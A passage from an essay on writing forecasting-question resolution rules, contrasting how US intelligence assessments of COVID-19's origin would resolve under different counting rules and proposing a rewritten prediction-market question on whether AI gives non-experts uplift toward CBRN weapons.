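Critics have accused officials of pushing the agencies towards each answer. The most detailed allegations concern pressure towards a natural origin, and come from James Erdman, a CIA officer who had worked on an ODNI review of the subject. He testified to the Senate under subpoena in May 2026. U.S. Right to Know's *CIA whistleblower alleges COVID lab-leak findings were suppressed by agency* gives his account of a CIA reassessment in 2022 and 2023:

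1. A team of ten analysts drafted a conclusion that the virus probably came from a laboratory. Eight of the ten leaned that way.
2. Managers gave the team a report that supposedly contradicted the draft and told it to reassess.
3. Six of the team's seven technical experts still favoured a laboratory origin.
4. Managers replaced the conclusion with "We may never precisely know the origins of SARS-CoV-2".

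Erdman said that the team's senior analyst objected in writing and that two other members complained to the CIA's ombudsman. He also said that the NIC had reached its own position in 2021 by a vote of its officials, five to one for a natural origin, and that he found no document explaining their reasons. If he is right, a forecaster can't tell whether the five had independent arguments or followed one persuasive colleague.

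The CIA dismissed the hearing as "dishonest political theater". Erdman acknowledged he had found no "smoking gun" showing a decision to cover anything up. He co-founded a group that opposed COVID vaccine mandates, which gives him a political interest but doesn't make his account false. His claims about the drafts are specific enough to check, but he and Senator Rand Paul, who chaired the hearing, said the CIA refused to provide the documents.

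Erdman also accused Anthony Fauci, who directed the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases until 2022, of steering the agencies towards scientists with conflicts of interest. US government grants had supported coronavirus research at WIV. ODNI repeated and extended the accusation in June 2026, when it released nearly 400 pages of records. U.S. Right to Know found that ODNI's press release went further than the records appeared to support. The records show that Fauci briefed intelligence officials, but also that officials decided in July 2021 not to ask him to review an assessment because people would see a conflict of interest. U.S. Right to Know has repeatedly sued agencies for records on the pandemic's origin, so it has little reason to defend the agencies.

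Fauci described himself in private notes as "almost certain" of a natural origin but open-minded about a leak, according to Michigan Public's *Rand Paul released Fauci's pandemic-era 'diary.'* (2026). *The Case Against Fauci Was Never About the Origins of COVID-19* (Anderson, 2026) reports that he declined to answer questions more than 100 times at a Senate hearing in July 2026. He did so on his lawyers' advice, and his silence isn't evidence for either explanation.

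One argument for pressure in the other direction is based on the release of the CIA's finding. John Ratcliffe published it two days after becoming the agency's director. He had told Congress in 2023 that a leak was the only explanation credibly supported by intelligence, science and common sense, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Chairman Paul Delivers Opening Remarks During Whistleblower Hearing*. The CIA had finished the assessment under Burns, so Ratcliffe probably influenced only its release, though a director who preferred the natural explanation might have left it classified.

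People who think politics shaped the CIA's finding disagree about whose politics were responsible. China accused the United States of politicising the issue. Paul, who thinks the virus leaked from a laboratory, called the same assessment a "cleanup operation" by outgoing Biden officials who wanted to claim that there was nothing left to find.

The 2026 press releases are the clearest evidence of political framing, because anyone can compare them with the agencies' published positions. Officials presented as fact an explanation that the FBI had held with moderate confidence and the CIA with low confidence. At least five other bodies had rejected it as the more likely explanation. The officials may have had classified grounds, but secrecy still prevents outsiders from checking. In November, a retired CIA officer disputed ODNI's claim that it couldn't release more records, saying the reports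 had stayed readable after redaction (Kamb (2026), in *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records*).

### Assessments from outside US intelligence

Unlike the White House, a World Health Organization (WHO) advisory group of 27 scientists leaned toward a natural origin. After three years of work, it reported in June 2025 that "the weight of available evidence" suggested a spillover from animals. Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026) also quotes the group as calling the origin "inconclusive" until more data became available, because it had not received much of the information it needed to assess a lab leak. WHO's director-general said that all hypotheses remained open.

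Under the template for hedged language, the CIA's finding would count as a YES for a laboratory origin, because "assesses" and "more likely" both qualify and low confidence doesn't disqualify it. The WHO group's finding would not count as a YES for a natural origin, because "suggests" doesn't qualify and the "best supported" of several explanations can still be less than 50% likely. A resolver would record the CIA's tentative opinion and reject that of a scientific group that had studied the question for three years. The rule makes the decision predictable, but it doesn't test which body has better evidence.

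Virologists who study the origins of pandemics are much less divided than the agencies. Some described the evidence for an animal origin as "overwhelming", citing studies that traced the earliest known cases and the virus to a market in Wuhan. A forecasting question judged by expert opinion could therefore have resolved in favour of a natural origin in the same year that one judged by the CIA's assessment resolved in favour of a laboratory origin.

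*Die Zeit* and *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported in March 2025 that Germany's foreign intelligence service had put the probability of a laboratory accident at 80–95% in a 2020 estimate that had stayed secret. A question on whether any Western intelligence service would publish such a finding by the end of 2020 would have resolved NO, even though the German service had already made one.

### Four rules applied to the same record

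Suppose a forecasting question asks whether US intelligence will find that a laboratory-associated incident most likely caused the pandemic. The table shows how the question would resolve at three deadlines under four rules, with two choices of lead agency. The nine bodies are the NIC and the eight agencies in ODNI's count. The last column assumes that bodies that announced no change kept their positions.

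| Rule for YES | End of 2021 | End of 2023 | End of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the nine bodies finds it | YES (1 of 9) | YES (2 of 9) | YES (3 of 9) |
| A majority of the nine finds it | NO | NO | NO |
| The lead agency finds it (CIA) | NO | NO | YES |
| The lead agency finds it (NIC) | NO | NO | NO |
| The latest statement by ODNI or an agency asserts it | NO | NO | YES |

The choice of rule affects a forecaster's score more than most disagreements about the virus do. A forecaster who gave 30% on the question with the June 2026 deadline would get a Brier score of 0.49 under the first rule and 0.09 under the second, on the same facts.

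The **any agency** rule fails badly when authorities disagree. A companion question on whether any agency favoured a natural origin would also have resolved YES at all three dates, although the two explanations are rivals. A forecaster can still learn from the rule that somebody in government takes a laboratory incident seriously, but not whether it is the better explanation.

A majority rule never produces both answers at once, but its result can depend on which bodies are counted. Five of the nine bodies favoured a natural origin, so the companion question would have resolved YES. If the writer had excluded the NIC because it isn't a separate agency, the count would have been four of eight, and the question would have resolved NO. A phrase such as "most US intelligence agencies" leaves the resolver to decide whether to include the NIC.

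Naming a single lead agency as judge avoids the counting problem, but the question writer has to choose well years in advance. The CIA and the NIC both looked like reasonable choices in 2021, and they ended up favoring opposite answers. The CIA's position also changed because its director asked for an answer.

A rule that follows the most recent statement lets an authority correct its mistakes, but it gives a press release as much weight as a formal assessment. It also encourages a government that wants a particular result to issue the last statement. If the rule had admitted international bodies, the answer would have moved from a laboratory origin (the CIA, January 2025) towards a natural origin (WHO's group, June 2025) and back to a laboratory origin (ODNI, June 2026), and neither change would have required new findings about the virus.

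Adding a confidence requirement would change the results again. If the question required at least moderate confidence, the any-agency rule would have produced a YES in 2021 because of one agency's assessment, and the CIA's 2025 finding wouldn't have counted. A resolver who had only ODNI's 2023 report couldn't have applied the requirement, because the report gave no confidence levels.

### Where AI uplift differs

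As in the COVID-19 dispute, the authorities on AI uplift have much of their evidence in common, that evidence is often thin, and the political stakes are high. AI companies can withhold a model or a test result, much as China withheld samples and records, though companies have cooperated with testers far more than China did with investigators.

The most important difference is that the pandemic started only once, while AI uplift is a capability that researchers can test again in a new trial with new participants. ODNI thought that its analysts could give a firmer answer only if they learned exactly how a person first caught the virus from an animal, or that a Wuhan laboratory had handled the virus before the outbreak. Fortune (2025) reported that intelligence officials have said the question may never be settled.

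A good trial can bring disagreeing institutes' estimates closer together, which the COVID intelligence couldn't do for the agencies. Suppose one institute gives a 30% chance that a model substantially helps novices, and another gives 70%. They agree on a trial that has an 80% chance of detecting such help if it exists and a 5% chance of a false positive if it doesn't.

| | First institute | Second institute |
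|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | 30% | 70% |
| After a positive result | 87% | 97% |
| After a negative result | 8% | 33% |

Either result would put both institutes on the same side of 50%, provided they accept the trial's design, including who counts as a novice and how much help is substantial. The question of the virus's origin is better defined, because the two explanations are fairly distinct and agencies could disagree without meaning different things by the question. Two AI institutes could accept every number in a trial and still disagree on whether a 1.4-fold benefit was uplift.

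An uplift test can also become impossible to repeat. Developers withdraw old models and change their safeguards, and people who have used chatbots for years may no longer resemble the novices of 2026. If institutes disagree in 2029 about whether a closed model gave novices uplift in 2026, and its developer has withdrawn that version, they will be arguing about a past event they cannot recreate, as the intelligence agencies are with the origin of COVID-19. Question writers can reduce this risk by choosing an open-weight model, or by setting a deadline that falls while testers can still use the model.

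## Writing the resolution clause for disagreement, hedging and silence

A question about COVID-19's origin could resolve YES or NO on the same record, depending on the rule its writer chose for combining the agencies' views. Someone writing a question on AI uplift has to choose such a rule years before knowing which authorities will disagree, hedge or publish nothing.

### Counting rules and their error rates

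Suppose three authorities judge uplift independently. Each has a 5% chance of announcing uplift that doesn't exist and a 50% chance of failing to announce uplift that does. A question that names only one of them has the same error rates. If it names all three, it can accept a finding from any one, or use a k-of-n rule, which requires findings from at least *k* of the *n* authorities. For two of three,

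P(false YES) = 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.007

P(missed YES) = 0.5³ + 3 × 0.5³ = 0.5

The last two columns of the table treat two of the three authorities as a single source, as if the International AI Safety Report only repeated AISI's findings.

| Rule for YES | False YES | Missed YES | False YES, two linked | Missed YES, two linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One named authority | 5% | 50% | 5% | 50% |
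| Any of three | 14% | 12.5% | 10% | 25% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 50% | 5% | 50% |
| All three | 0.01% | 87.5% | 0.25% | 75% |

If two of the three authorities are linked, the two-of-three rule is no better than naming one authority, because the linked pair always supplies both findings or neither. The writer can count the pair as one source and still require two findings. That cuts false YESes to 0.25%, but the question then fails to resolve YES 75% of the time when uplift is real. Both rates are the same if one of three independent authorities stops publishing.

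The exchange Kalshi has a k-of-n rule for American elections. Under its *CFTC Emergency Rule Filing Regarding the Determination of Election Contracts* (2025), a contract can settle early once four of eight named news organisations have declared the same winner and none has contradicted them. A television network and its local affiliates count as one source.

The best rule depends partly on the prior probability of uplift. If that probability is 60%, any-of-three gives the wrong resolution 13% of the time and two-of-three 30%. If it is below about 27%, two-of-three is wrong less often. A YES is also stronger evidence of uplift under two-of-three, where it raises a 60% probability to 99%, compared with 90% under any-of-three.

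### Ranked lists and fallback panels

With a ranked list, the question resolves on the conclusion of the highest-placed authority that has published one. For some elections, Kalshi looks first to the official electoral authority, then to international bodies such as the Carter Center, and then to the press. A ranked list gives a different result from an any-of-three rule only when a higher-placed authority reports no uplift, because the authorities below it are then not consulted.

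Suppose half of each authority's misses are silences and half are published conclusions that there is no uplift. Suppose also that each authority stays silent half the time when uplift doesn't exist. A ranked list of three authorities then has a false YES rate of about 9% and a missed YES rate of 34%. The list's weak point is that the resolver must decide what counts as a conclusion. If AISI came first and called its tests "inconclusive", the resolver wouldn't know whether to stop there or move on to CAISI.

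A fallback panel can decide the cases that counting handles badly. Suppose two findings mean YES, none means NO, and a single finding sends the question to a panel that is right 77% of the time, the accuracy calculated earlier for five experts whose errors partly overlap. Then

P(false YES) = 0.007 + 0.135 × 0.23 = 0.04

P(missed YES) = 1 − (0.5 + 0.375 × 0.77) = 0.21

where 0.135 and 0.375 are the chances of exactly one finding without and with uplift. The combination misses far less than two-of-three and has far fewer false YESes than any-of-three. At a 60% chance of uplift, the organisers would need the panel about 28% of the time. The real error rates would be somewhat higher, because the panel would read the same reports that misled the authorities.

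The organisers should name the panel before anyone knows what will be disputed, because after that each side can guess how a candidate for arbiter would rule. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether a restaurant would "regularly" sell a cultured-meat dish for under $100 by the end of 2021. Near the deadline it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" or even "restaurant" meant, and an arbiter had to settle the matter.

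### Fractional resolution and annulment

A platform can also resolve an unclear question at 50%, in which case the Brier formula uses 0.5 as the outcome. A forecaster who expects YES with 20% probability, NO with 40% and an unclear result with 40% gets the best expected score by reporting 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 40%. Readers can't tell from that number how much of it came from belief in uplift rather than the expectation of an unclear result.

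Kalshi has settled a market by splitting the payout between YES and NO holders at the last price. When the rapper Cardi B danced at the 2026 Super Bowl halftime show, it was unclear whether she was also singing and whether she had "performed". Fortune (2026) reported that Kalshi paid 26 cents per YES contract and 74 cents per NO contract, while its rival Polymarket resolved its own contract YES and then faced a dispute. A trader who had paid 90 cents for NO on Kalshi therefore lost 16 cents, though nobody had shown that the bet was wrong. A YES holder complained to the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), according to Steptoe's *It's Not on the House*. Traders who expect such a settlement could also profit by moving the price just before trading stops.

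Annulling a question at least avoids making up a result, but forecasters who expect to lose have a reason to argue for it. One participant in Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* considered a trader's demand for annulment a strong sign that the market shouldn't be annulled.

### How four platforms handle unclear statements

Metaculus publishes default rules for its administrators. A question's resolution criteria override its background notes if the two conflict. If a source becomes defunct, obsolete or inadequate, the administrators look for a functional equivalent, unless the question says it tracks only one body's publications. They may clarify an open question, usually while it is new. If official accounts conflict, they can resolve the question as Ambiguous. Metaculus' *Question Writing* tells writers not to let the question's author or other members decide how it resolves,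 so a writer who wants an outside panel has to ask for a Resolution Council.

Manifold's question authors often settle unclear wording in the comments. On one question about a risk threshold, a trader pointed out that existing models without safeguards could probably explain how to make a known chemical weapon, which seemed to satisfy the literal wording. The author replied that he would read the threshold as he believed Anthropic had meant it, and would ask the company if necessary. This approach is quick and sensible, but it requires forecasters to predict one person's judgment.

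Kalshi names a "Source Agency" in each contract. Under its January 2025 rulebook, Kalshi could replace an agency that became unavailable or changed significantly, and move the expiration date if data were late. It could also refer an unclear outcome to an internal committee, which had 24 hours to make a final decision. Employees of a Source Agency couldn't trade on its contracts, so AISI's staff couldn't have bet on a contract that named AISI.

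Important exceptions belong near the headline, because even a clear rule can surprise people. In March 2026, Kalshi reimbursed fees and net losses after a market on Iran's leader Ali Khamenei didn't pay out on his death as traders expected. Kalshi's chief executive said the exception for deaths had always been in the market's rules, according to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*.

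Polymarket hands most of its decisions to UMA, a separate system that works as follows.

1. Someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, typically $750.
2. Anyone who disagrees has two hours to post an equal bond and dispute it.
3. A first dispute leads to a new proposal and another chance to challenge it.
4. After a second dispute, the two sides submit evidence for one or two days, and holders of UMA's token then vote.

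Polymarket can add clarifications to a question, but they must not change its basic intent. Only 0.2% of its contracts reach a vote, a spokeswoman said in Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage*. Some of the token holders who vote had bet on the markets they were judging, according to a *Wall Street Journal* analysis summarised in Chepkova's *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (2026). Since September 2025, Polymarket has been able to restrict proposals to approved people. In the first month, incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68%, according to UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025).

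### Zelenskyy's suit and Strategy's bitcoin

In 2025 Polymarket traders bet on whether Ukraine's President Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit before July. The rules relied on "a consensus of credible reporting" and didn't define "suit". In June he wore an outfit that both the *New York Post* and an official Polymarket account called a suit, according to Protos' *Polymarket suitgate*. But UMA had decided in May that a similar outfit wasn't a suit.

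The first proposed answer was YES. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* records that UMA's voters then sided against it in three successive disputes, each time with more than 92% of the voting power. Polymarket issued a clarification that no consensus of credible reporting existed, and the market resolved NO on 8 July. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* puts the total volume at $242 million, more than 57% of it from the last six days, when the market should already have been settled. What Zelenskyy wore was no longer in doubt by then, so those traders were betting on how the market would be resolved.

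The source clause didn't specify which outlets counted, how many made a consensus, or whether a headline was enough. A question that resolves on "expert consensus that AI gives novices uplift" has the same gaps. A single adjective can cause a similar problem. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, describes a market delayed by disagreement over the word "permanent", and "material" uplift is at least as hard to define.

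Another dispute was about dates. The company Strategy sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May 2026 and disclosed the sale on 1 June. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* reports that a Polymarket contract on whether the company would sell any bitcoin by 31 May resolved NO, with about 98.6% of the voting power in favour. COIN360 reported that the June contract resolved YES on the basis of the same disclosure.

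Uplift findings take much longer to appear than company filings. If AISI finished a trial in November 2029 and published it the following January, a question with a deadline at the end of 2029 would raise the same dispute. A writer can avoid it by setting two dates, one for the end of the tests and a later one for publication.

### Whether silence should mean NO

Silence should mean NO if the question is whether an institute or panel will report a finding. For example, "Will AISI report that AI gives novices uplift by the end of 2029?" should resolve NO if AISI reports nothing. If the question is whether AI gives novices uplift, AISI's silence leaves the answer unclear, and Metaculus may resolve a question as Ambiguous when the available material lacks the information needed to resolve it.

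The choice changes what forecasters report. The imaginary cautious institute from earlier announces uplift 30% of the time when uplift exists and 3% when it doesn't. Suppose it also publishes a finding of no uplift 5% of the time when uplift exists and 20% when it doesn't. A forecaster who puts the chance of uplift at 60% should then expect a positive statement with 19% probability, a negative one with 11%, and silence with 70%.

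If silence means NO, the best forecast is 19%. If silence annuls the question, the forecaster need only consider cases with a statement, and the best forecast is 0.192 / 0.302, or 64%. That is much closer to the forecaster's real belief, but the question is scored only 30% of the time.

Annulling on silence fails completely if the institute never publishes negative conclusions, because every scored question then resolves YES and forecasters can report 99% without risk. For this reason, Metaculus warns against questions whose only realistic outcomes are YES and annulment. A question about uplift itself should include an annulment clause for silence only if somebody is likely to publish a negative result. The clause could read: "If no source has published a conclusion either way by the deadline, the resolver annuls the question."

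Both rules create incentives to delay a report. If silence means NO, anyone who has bet on NO profits when the report comes late, and a developer with a right of review may be able to delay it. Annulling the question removes that profit but still lets the developer prevent a YES. AISI is unlikely to time its reports around a small play-money market, but a large real-money market could tempt someone involved in the review to cause a delay.

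### Renamed bodies, leaks, retractions and ministers

A successor clause can pass the role of judge to whichever body keeps the institute's name or to whichever body takes over its work. Using the name is simpler, but it is less safe if the tests move to another body. The clause also has to cover the case where nobody continues the tests.

Leaks could reveal findings that a government keeps secret, but a strict clause excludes them because a resolver can't authenticate a leaked document, and accepting one would reward a trader for forging or stealing it. The German intelligence service's estimate on COVID-19's origin, which newspapers revealed in 2025, wouldn't count under such a clause unless the service confirmed it. Findings that a government declassifies before the deadline count like any others.

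Kalshi's election rule sets a 48-hour wait in case a news organisation retracts its call. Scientific errors take longer to find, so 30 days is more sensible for an uplift study, though that would have been too short for the reanalysis of the laboratory trial. The clause should also distinguish a retraction from a missing web page, because the Commerce Department's announcement of its testing agreements disappeared from its website in May 2026 without anyone withdrawing the agreements.

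If a minister contradicts an institute's technical report, the report should prevail, because it contains the evidence. This rule doesn't help if the minister makes the institute change the report itself. A panel that can read the original data is a better defence against that.

### The Manifold question rewritten

The following version replaces the five routes in *Will AI provide significant uplift to CBRN threat creation*. The reason for each clause is in italics. Question writers can copy clauses 10 to 14 into other questions with little change.

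**Will official findings show that AI had at least doubled non-experts' success at a step towards a CBRN weapon by the end of 2029?**

1. **Sources.** The sources are AISI, CAISI and the International AI Safety Report. *Two of them test models and the third reviews published evidence, while the industry-run Frontier Model Forum would be judging its own members' products.*
2. **Finding.** A source makes a finding if it states, or judges "likely" or stronger, that AI increases success as clauses 3 to 6 require. "May", "could", "suggests" and "could not rule out" do not qualify. *Those phrases give the resolver no usable probability.*
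3. **People.** Non-experts are people with no degree in science or engineering and at most two weeks' practical experience of the task. *The original switches between "high-school educated" people, "non-experts" and people without scientific training.*
4. **Task.** People physically carry out a step in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a harmless stand-in for that step. Written plans and test answers do not count. *AISI's study of written protocols and the laboratory trial gave very different results.*
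5. **Size.** The source publishes or cites success rates showing that people with AI succeed at least twice as often as similar people with other tools, such as web search. An odds ratio alone does not count. *"Significant" and "materially" leave the amount to the reader.*
6. **Model.** Any AI model counts, with or without safeguards. *Testers often receive versions without safeguards, and the question is about capability.*
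7. **Dates.** The tests end by 31 December 2029, and the source publishes its finding by 30 June 2030. *Six months allows for ordinary delays in writing and review.*
8. **Count.** Two findings resolve the question YES if no source has published the opposite conclusion. If there is only one finding, or a source contradicts a finding, the panel decides. Findings that rely on the same experiment count as one. *Two findings protect against one body's mistake, and the panel can rescue a correct finding that stands alone.*
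9. **Panel.** Five people, drawn by lot from 15 named when the question opens, decide by majority whether the public evidence shows the increase. If five cannot serve, the resolver annuls the question. *Nobody can then choose members for their views on a dispute that has already begun.*
10. **Successors.** If a source changes its name, it remains a source. If it closes or stops assessing AI, the public body that takes over most of that work replaces it. If there is no such body, the source counts as silent. *The original's names for both institutes were already out of date in 2025.*
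11. **Terminology.** If a source uses another word for AI, such as "super intelligence", the resolver goes by the systems it assessed. *An order about vocabulary should not change the answer.*
12. **Secrecy.** Classified, leaked or privately shared findings count only if the source publishes or publicly confirms the details by the publication deadline. *The resolver has to be able to check them.*
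13. **Retractions.** The resolver waits 30 days after the finding that would settle the question, and ignores any finding that its source withdraws with written reasons in that time. Removing a web page is not a withdrawal. Later retractions do not change the result. *Forecasters need a final answer, but an early correction should count.*
14. **Ministers.** If a minister or a press release contradicts a source's technical report, the technical report counts. *The government's press release on AISI's Trends Report differed from the technical text in both directions.*
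15. **Silence.** If no source has made a finding by 30 June 2030, the question resolves NO, whatever the reason. *The headline is about official findings, so their absence answers it.*

The rewrite drops the original's routes through regulation and criminal cases, which could resolve the question YES without any real uplift. It also drops the separate routes for published studies, although the International AI Safety Report could still cite such a study. The twofold threshold is a matter of choice. Another Manifold question conveys the same idea without a number by excluding a model that acts like "a somewhat better search engine".

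This version's weakness is its strictness. If each source misses real uplift half the time, the panel rule fails to resolve YES in 21% of cases where uplift is real. If CAISI publishes nothing for the whole period, that rate rises to about 37%. If clauses 2 to 5 are so demanding that each source misses real uplift 80% of the time, the rate is about 60%. A writer who finds that too high could lower the threshold to a 1.5-fold increase or add a fourth source.

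### Four invented situations

The table compares the two versions of the question. In every case, assume that nothing else happens that could satisfy the original's other routes.

| Situation | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear finding.** AISI reports that 20% of non-experts grew a virus with web search and 50% did with AI. CAISI finds 10% and 25% in a separate trial. | Probably YES | YES |
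| **Hedge.** AISI writes that AI "may have materially lowered barriers" for non-experts, and CAISI "could not rule out" the same. | Depends on the resolver | NO |
| **Conflict.** AISI reports 20% and 50%. CAISI reports 20% and 22% in its own trial and concludes that AI does not double success. | Probably YES | The panel decides |
| **Silence.** AISI finds a doubling in 2029, but a developer's review delays the report until August 2030. | NO | NO |

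In the first case, the original is only "probably" YES because neither institute used the words "materially lowered barriers", and growing a virus is only part of creating a threat. The original's main flaw is that one source is enough for a YES, and the criteria give CAISI's contrary result no weight. A panel could check whether the two trials used the same models and equally inexperienced participants. If AISI had tested a newer model, both results could be right, and the panel should vote YES because any model counts.

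The silent case is a missed YES if readers take the question to be about uplift. Moving the publication deadline to the end of 2030 would have included this report, but some other report would eventually miss that deadline too.

### Splitting the question in two

A question writer could ask separate questions about what an institute states and what a study measures. The first might be "Will AISI or CAISI publish a finding by the end of 2029 that AI at least doubles non-experts' success at growing a virus?" It would resolve NO if neither body published anything on the subject. Metaculus already hosts similar questions about developers' ratings of their own models.

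The measurement question would be "In the first randomised trial of at least 300 non-experts that is published by the end of 2029 and compares AI with web search for growing a virus, will the AI group's success rate be at least twice the web search group's?" The resolver would only have to divide one success rate by the other. If nobody published such a trial, the platform would annul the question. Annulment wouldn't create the bias here that it does with a cautious institute, provided researchers publish their results whatever they find. The question writer can encourage this by accepting only trials that researchers registered in advance.

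The measurement question also has drawbacks. It covers one task, so it would resolve NO even if AI greatly helped with chemical weapons. Chance also matters near the threshold. If AI exactly doubles the success rate, a trial will show a ratio below two about half the time. Such trials are also so expensive that nobody may run one, which would leave years of forecasts unscored.

Splitting the market also divides the forecasters. The original market had only six traders, and readers would learn very little from two markets with three traders each. Each extra clause or question also takes effort to write and read. A commenter in *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* argued that if every question needed Metaculus' level of precision, many people wouldn't bother asking them. That argument is fair for a casual market, but weaker if officials or journalists will quote the price.

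Metaculus lets a writer link two questions as a "conditional pair", in which people forecast the second question twice, once assuming that the first resolves YES and once assuming NO. The platform later annuls the forecast whose assumption turned out false. With the trial as the first question, the official statement as the second, and enough forecasters, the pair would estimate how likely the institutes are to announce uplift when a trial has measured it and when it has not. Those are close to the two probabilities a reader needs to work back from a forecast of the official statement to the probability of uplift.
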